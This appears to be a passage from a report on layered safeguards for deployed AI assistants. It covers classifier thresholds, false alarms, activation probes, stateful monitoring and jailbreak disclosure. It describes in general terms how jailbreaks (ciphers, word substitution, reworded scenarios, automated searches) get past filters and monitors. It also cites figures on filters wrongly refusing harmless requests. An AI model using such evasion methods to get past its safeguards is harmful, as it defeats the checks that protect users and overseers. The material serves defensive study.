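The exchange classifier checks batches of tokens, so some text can appear between the moment the answer becomes recognisably harmful and the moment the display stops. If the filter checks every b tokens, each check takes d seconds, and the assistant displays r tokens a second, the user can see up to

b + rd

further tokens. With checks every 20 tokens, half a second per check and 40 tokens a second, that is 40 tokens, or about 30 words. A display that runs 40 tokens behind the model would hide them.

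Filters that reason before giving a verdict are slower. While a five-second check runs, the same assistant could show 220 more tokens, enough for a complete help-desk answer. OpenAI reports that it sometimes runs its internal version of gpt-oss-safeguard in the background, so that users don't have to wait, and intervenes if the check finds something unsafe. This works when the company mainly wants to stop a long conversation or suspend an account, but a user could read a bank secret that fits in one sentence before the check finishes.

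For such secrets, the bank can hold the whole answer until the check has finished. To limit delays, it can do this only when a fast classifier detects a sensitive subject, such as disputes. OpenAI also uses small classifiers to decide which content its slower filter should examine. The slower filter never examines what the fast classifier misses, so the fast classifier has to err on the side of flagging.

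Published success rates can hide this problem. In one part of *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the researchers ran their filters on stored jailbreaks and counted an attack as blocked if the filter flagged it at any point, even near the end. They acknowledge that this way of counting may underestimate how often attacks succeed.

### Thresholds that spare honest customers

A filter may give a harmful answer a high score and still let it through, because the company has set the threshold higher to avoid blocking honest people. Let π be the share of answers that are harmful, c the share of those that the filter catches, and f its false-positive rate. For each harmful answer it catches, the filter blocks

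(1 − π)f / (πc)

harmless ones. Gehrmann and colleagues give an example in which one query in 10,000 is malicious and the filter wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Even if it caught every malicious query, it would block about 100 honest ones for each. At Llama Guard 4's published rates for English answers, 69% caught and 11% wrongly flagged, the figure would be about 1,600. Everyday answers are probably easier to classify than those in Meta's test, but the rate would have to fall enormously before a bank could accept it.

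Anthropic made the opposite trade-off when it compared its exchange classifier with the older filters. It set both systems' thresholds to refuse only 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot use. A company that fixes the refusal rate this way has to accept whatever detection rate results.

The bank can reduce the trade-off by using a lower threshold for answers about disputes than for answers about opening hours, and by sending doubtful answers to a stronger check or a member of staff instead of blocking them. But honest customers with a disputed payment, who most need a quick answer, would face most of the extra delays.

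### Harm through a tool call

An assistant with tools can do harm that never appears in its answer. For example, it can change another customer's address and then write "Your request is complete", which contains nothing for a text filter to block. Llama Guard 4's categories help little, since the only one written for tool use concerns code interpreters.

The bank therefore has to check the tool call before running it. Ordinary software can verify many of the facts, such as whether the account belongs to the customer, the payment is within a limit, and the courier recorded a delivery. A filter can then judge what that software can't, using the same exchange approach. In the earlier example of a parcel that had arrived, the filter should block the claim for non-delivery. Each test pair would contain identical tool calls after different conversations.

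The bank's test results for the filter apply only to the format it tested, as the filters in *ToolRosetta* show. Checking the tool call also can't expose a lie that the bank's records don't contradict. If a customer falsely says the parcel never arrived, and the courier kept no record of the delivery, the conversation and the tool call will be the same as an honest customer's.

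## How well do combined checks work, and what do they cost?

In early 2025, Anthropic reported that its combined filters cut the success rate of a large set of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but added almost a quarter to the cost of running the model. A year later, a newer system added only about 1% to the cost and refused about one real request in 2,000. Both systems guard against a few extreme dangers, mainly weapons of mass destruction, so a bank can't assume that its own filters will do as well.

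### Filters trained from written rules

Sharma and colleagues described the first system, which had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Both learned from a "constitution", a list in plain language of what to allow and what to block. The list allowed recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. According to Anthropic, the researchers used Claude and this list to generate many example prompts and answers, then translated them and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks. They added harmless questions from a contractor to reduce false alarms. When a new kind of attack appears, the company can revise the list and generate new examples instead of waiting to collect real ones.

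The researchers tested the system with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. Of these, 86% worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% worked on the protected version, so the classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that refusal training had let through (1 − 4.4/86 ≈ 0.95). The classifiers also raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations, too few to be statistically significant. Computing costs rose by 23.7%.

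In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack the system for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight test questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Successful methods included ciphers and substituted words. The system's weakness to these methods later led Anthropic to develop the exchange classifier.

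The public test was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week and didn't act against people who kept triggering them.

### A closer check only when needed

The exchange classifier made the system harder to break but used 50% more compute than the two filters it replaced. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes how Anthropic then reduced the compute by having a small classifier check every conversation and pass anything suspicious to a larger one, which makes the final decision. Because a false alarm at the first stage leads only to a second check, Anthropic can set that stage to flag far more conversations than it would be practical to refuse.

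If the first stage costs a per conversation, the second costs b, and a share e of conversations reaches the second stage, the average cost is

a + eb

In the first version of this design, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. If b is the large classifier's compute, the average was 0.33b + 0.10b = 0.43b, and the small classifier accounted for 77% of that. Escalating fewer conversations would have saved little, so the researchers looked for a first stage that used less compute.

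They found one in the model's own activations, which it computes anyway as it writes. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. At token t,

pₜ = σ(w · ψₜ + b)

where ψₜ is the list of activations from all the model's layers, w is the list of weights, b here is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, this takes about 377,000 operations per token. Running a separate classifier with only 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations, over 20,000 times as many.

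Training the probe was less simple, because each training example had one label for the whole exchange. Suppose that two answers begin with the same harmless introduction and only one goes on to explain how to make a weapon. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout the introduction. The researchers instead gave the error at each token a weight of

wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σ exp(zₛ/τ)

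where zₜ is the probe's average score over the latest 16 tokens, before conversion to a probability, τ sets how uneven the weights are, and the sum covers all the positions in the exchange. Tokens that the probe considers harmless barely count, so it can score the introduction as harmless without a penalty. A confident false alarm counts heavily. The averaging prevents a single odd token from triggering the probe.

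When the probe flags an exchange, the final score gives 55% weight to the probe's score and 45% to the larger classifier's. The two work well together because they use different evidence and their scores on jailbreak attempts are less correlated than those of two separate classifiers. Combining filters helps less when they tend to miss the same attacks, as Llama Guard's results on prompts and answers showed.

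Anthropic also argues, plausibly, that a model's internal activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its answers. However, Chua and colleagues found that requests disguised as code produced almost no internal signal of harm in a small open model. The probe also raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did.

### Results of the 2026 system

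The researchers ran the finished system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%. The table compares this system with earlier designs, with costs shown relative to the separate input and output filters, which are set at 100.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
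|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing power is the clearest gain. Anthropic estimates that the final system uses roughly 1% of the computing power needed to run Claude Opus 4. The percentage would be higher for a model that needs less computing power but has the same filters.

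The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell 87%, from 0.38% for the original 2025 system to 0.05%. But the researchers' later version of the original design already had a rate of 0.073%, so most of the drop came before the probe. Two of the intermediate designs also refused less than the final one.

People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, in about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak that worked on all eight test questions. One vulnerability is too few for a precise comparison with the other designs. The separate filters and the final system had 14 vulnerabilities between them. If the two were equally weak, the final system would have at most one of the 14 about 15% of the time. If it were only as strong as the two intermediate designs, a result this good would occur by chance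 about half the time. The evidence that the final system greatly reduces cost with no visible loss of protection is stronger than the evidence that it further improves protection.

Whether testers find a universal jailbreak also depends on who the testers are. Participants in Anthropic's paid programme found none for the third system in the table either, but experts outside the programme found at least one, with substantial effort and automated tools.

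### Which combinations help

Few companies can read the activations of the model they use or train classifiers on Anthropic's scale. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested what a deployer can do with ready-made parts. They compared 15 defences of three kinds: guards that check the prompt, methods that alter the prompt, and guards that check the answer together with the prompt. They tested the defences against five attacks, chosen from 19, that worked well on undefended models. Each attack had between 5 and 80 tries at each harmful request, depending on the type of attack, and succeeded on a request if any try worked.

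For each attack, let A be its success rate without defences and A′ its rate with them. The study's main measure is the average of

(A − A′) / A

A score of 90% means the defences removed nine-tenths of an attack's successes on average. The researchers also had a model compare the protected assistants' answers to ordinary instructions with those of a reference model, to measure how much the defences reduced quality.

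| Defences | Cut in attack success | Change in answer quality | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two prompt guards | 82.3% | −7.0% | 0.23 seconds |
| Two answer guards | 83.7% | −7.4% | 0.13 seconds |
| Both pairs | 94.6% | −7.8% | 0.48 seconds |
| Three prompt guards | 94.2% | −9.9% | 0.27 seconds |
| Both pairs and a safety reminder | 96.7% | −10.2% | −0.03 seconds |

The prompt guards in the first row are Meta's small Prompt Guard 2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. The answer guards are Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. With both pairs in use, the attacks kept 5.4% of their success rate, compared with about 17% with either pair alone. If the pairs had missed attacks independently, the figure would have been about 2.9% (0.177 × 0.163), so they missed the same attacks more often than chance would predict.

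The benefit of adding answer guards to prompt guards varied greatly between attacks. One attack has another model reword the request and place it in a scenario. Against GPT-3.5, it got harmful answers to 50% of requests with prompt guards alone, 9% with answer guards alone and 4% with both. Another attack hides the request in a series of other prompts. It succeeded 21% of the time with prompt guards alone, 55% with answer guards alone and 16% with both.

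The row with three prompt guards is evidence against the claim that a company must check answers. Adding WildGuard to the first pair of prompt guards did almost as much good as adding two answer guards. It reduced answer quality more, but added less delay and used less memory. However, all the attacks in this test were single messages from the user. The test left out gradual escalation and harmful instructions in web pages, which a check on the user's latest message is more likely to miss.

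Altering the prompt did little to stop attacks. The four methods that Luo and Han tested in detail, including safety reminders and examples of refusals, each cut attack success by 2% to 18% when used alone. The best combination of them cut it by 30.5% but lowered answer quality by 13.9%. Adding a reminder to the two answer guards did not change their average. Adding it to both pairs of guards removed over a third of the remaining successes but made answers worse. The total delay fell slightly, probably because the reminder made the model's answers shorter.

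These results come from Vicuna and GPT-3.5, two models from 2023. Luo and Han repeated part of the test on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with a mostly new set of requests. The two pairs of guards cut attack success by 92.3% and 96.1%. They also blocked 8.0% and 7.2% of 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, though the models refused none of them without guards. A lighter system with only Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard, both checking prompts, blocked 1.2% of the harmless prompts and still cut attack success by 90.4% and 84.8%. But it lowered the quality of ordinary answers more, so the two measures of how guards affect honest users rank the systems differently.

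None of the attackers changed their methods in response to the guards. Luo and Han also left out the strongest commercial models, because the attacks almost never worked on them in early trials. The study is therefore more useful for comparing combinations than for predicting how often an attack on a current assistant will succeed.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

If attacks are as rare as in Gehrmann and colleagues' example (one in 10,000), a company that handles a million conversations receives 100 malicious ones. A filter that catches 96 of them and has a false-positive rate of 6% also flags about 60,000 harmless conversations.

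| False-positive rate | False alarms | False alarms per attack caught | Share of alarms that are real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 60,000 | 625 | 0.16% |
| 0.38% | 3,800 | 40 | 2.5% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 5 | 16% |

If an employee needed five minutes to review each alarm, reviewing them all would take about 5,000 hours in the first row and about 42 in the last. If the filter blocked the conversations instead, 60,000 honest customers would go without an answer in the first case and 500 in the second.

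The table keeps detection at 96% to show the effect of false alarms alone, but a higher threshold would also catch fewer attacks. Anthropic's 0.05% is the share of all traffic that its system flagged, so it may include a few real attacks.

Llama Guard wrongly flagged 6% of the deliberately sensitive but harmless prompts that Xin and colleagues used. A company would see a lower rate in ordinary traffic, because most people ask a chatbot about things like recipes, spreadsheets or opening hours, which a filter can easily pass.

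*SelfGuard* (2026) shows that wording strongly affects how often a jailbreak detector flags harmless prompts. The researchers tested their detector, which checks prompts that combine text and images, on three sets of 218 harmless examples each. It wrongly flagged 40 examples (18%) in the set with alarming vocabulary. It wrongly flagged fewer in the other two sets, one with role-play instructions and one with images that didn't quite match the text.

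A company can estimate its own rate by weighting the two kinds of traffic. If a share s of harmless conversations concerns sensitive subjects, the overall false-positive rate is

f = s × f(sensitive) + (1 − s) × f(ordinary)

The same filter can produce false alarms at different rates on different assistants, so a bank can't rely on the rate measured on a general chatbot. Suppose the filter wrongly flags 6% of sensitive conversations and 0.01% of ordinary ones. If 1% of a general chatbot's conversations are sensitive, the overall rate is about 0.07%, or 700 false alarms in a million conversations. If a fifth of a bank assistant's conversations are sensitive because they concern disputes or fraud, the rate is about 1.2%, or 12,000 in a million.

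The two-stage design makes many of these alarms harmless. Anthropic's probe escalates 55,000 conversations in a million, nearly as many as the 60,000 in the first row, but the system refuses only about 500. A bank could use the same design, with Llama Guard as the first stage and a slower filter that applies the bank's written policy as the second. Any attack that the first stage missed would still get through.

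### The providers' own layers

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes similar layers for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. A fast classifier then picks out conversations about these subjects and sends them to a slower model, which reasons about the answer and can block it. For some higher-risk uses, classifiers also monitor the model's activations. If they detect a warning sign, the system pauses the answer until a separate check clears or blocks it. OpenAI trains the model's biology refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail together.

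The non-profit SecureBio tested these safeguards on biology questions. With them, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also wrongly refused 4.7% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for Sol.

Four private red-teaming companies also attacked Astra's safeguards. OpenAI told them which layer had blocked each attempt, which ordinary users wouldn't know. The testers found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that got help writing software exploits, and the company says it has addressed them. It also thinks some universal jailbreaks likely exist for any model of this kind.

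In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because the model is better at cyberattacks, knowing that its classifiers would block some harmless uses. These classifiers raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch but still trigger more often than Claude Opus 5's. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Franco's thousands of attacks on Fable 5.1 drew many harmful answers, but the model was tested without the filters of a finished product, and the attacks covered many less dangerous subjects.

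Users notice the wide margin. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, complained that asking a "(sometimes comically) broad range of biological questions" sent users of Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. This is better for an honest user than a refusal, but the user still gets a worse answer from a service they chose for its quality.

The checks described in these documents focus on weapons and cyberattacks, so they are unlikely to block an answer about which disputes a bank pays without investigating. A deployer gets the provider's general refusals but has to build most of its own fraud protection, with less training data and fewer testers than Anthropic or OpenAI.

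### Why the company has to look beyond one message

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that a fully automated search defeated two of the strongest deployed filter systems, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5.

Filters like these judge each conversation or message separately, without considering an attacker's earlier failed attempts. Better filters make the search for a jailbreak longer but don't end it. A company that looks at the attempts together can recognise the search and stop it. UK AISI sent hundreds of thousands of messages from accounts that the companies had exempted from bans, and it notes that repeated flags on a standard account would probably lead to a ban.

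In symbols, an ordinary filter computes C(xₜ) from the current message xₜ. A monitor that keeps a record computes

C(xₜ, Sₜ₋₁), then Sₜ = U(Sₜ₋₁, xₜ)

where S is the record of what has happened so far and U is the rule for updating it. The record could be as simple as the number of flags on an account.

Even this simple count eases the problem of false alarms, because three flags are much stronger evidence of an attack than one. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.05% of an honest customer's messages. If the errors are independent, a customer who sends 200 messages a year has about a 10% chance of at least one flag but only about a 0.015% chance of three or more. An attacker whose messages trigger the filter half the time will have three flags after six messages on average.

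The errors won't be fully independent, because some honest customers have unusual needs. A fraud victim may ask many questions about how the fraud worked, and a researcher may trigger the filter every day. The company should therefore use the count to decide whose conversations to review, not to suspend accounts automatically.

A company can also look for similar messages across all its users, in case an attacker uses many accounts. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that groups messages by meaning and blocks a whole group if it looks like an attack. The monitor cut the success rates of two automated searches from 77% to 0% and from 80% to 9%. Attackers who adapted to it got past it up to 100% of the time. Blocking a group can shut out honest users who ask about the same subject.

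The researchers deliberately gave the monitor no information about accounts. A bank has that information, but the model's provider may have much less. If all the bank's customers reach the model through the bank's own connection, the provider sees one business account unless the bank passes on a separate identifier for each customer. Without those identifiers, only the bank can link a fraudster's messages to each other.

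### Acting on accounts

OpenAI sends accounts that reach a certain level of risk to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a person. It can also make the model more cautious for a higher-risk account, so that it refuses questions it would answer for most people. This is a useful middle option when the evidence is uncertain. Similarly, a bank's assistant could pass a suspicious customer's disputes to staff instead of filing them, while still letting the customer check a balance.

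Relaxing filters for approved users can reduce harm to honest users. OpenAI runs separate access programmes that give verified security researchers and eligible life-science organisations some help that is blocked for others. It still monitors these users and prohibits the most dangerous requests.

Monitoring over time requires a company to store conversations, which reduces users' privacy. Mowshowitz notes that Fable 5 users must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. A bank's records would include customers' financial problems as well as failed jailbreaks, so the bank would need to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

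### Repairing and reporting jailbreaks

A company that discovers a jailbreak can add it and similar examples to a filter's training data, then check that the retrained filter stops the jailbreak without blocking more honest users. OpenAI keeps earlier jailbreaks and tests new models against them, because a later change can make an old jailbreak work again. A deployer can change its own filters and system prompt, but usually only the provider can retrain the model. Until the provider does so, other companies that use the same model may also be vulnerable.

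Repairs often depend on outsiders reporting the jailbreaks they find. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, the jailbreak researchers Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe how difficult this can be. As of August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with formal ways to report jailbreaks. Both ran paid programmes for jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction, but participants had to be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's terms prohibited participants from disclosing even repaired jailbreaks without its consent.

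Publishing a working jailbreak too early would help criminals, and the agreements are meant to prevent that. But they can also stop a researcher from warning another provider whose model has the same weakness. The developers grade the severity of reports themselves, often by criteria they don't publish, and have a reason to play down failures. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have a stake in better treatment for researchers, but they quote the programmes' own terms.

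Anthropic has a more open programme for reporting jailbreaks that make Fable 5 help with cyberattacks. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish the findings at a time agreed with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure, after the US government reportedly suspended access to the model over an alleged jailbreak within days of its launch.

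Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google argues that these programmes are unsuited to the problem because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. It directs people to the feedback buttons in its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. The feedback buttons also give researchers no way to describe a general jailbreak method. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI's address for safety problems and received only an automated reply.

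The two researchers want an independent organisation to receive reports, grade them by a common standard and notify every affected company. Whoever reported a flaw could publish the findings after companies had a limited time to fix it. The CERT Coordination Center in the United States has handled flaws in conventional software this way since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to that centre. The tool is still at an early stage, and AI companies can choose whether to take part.
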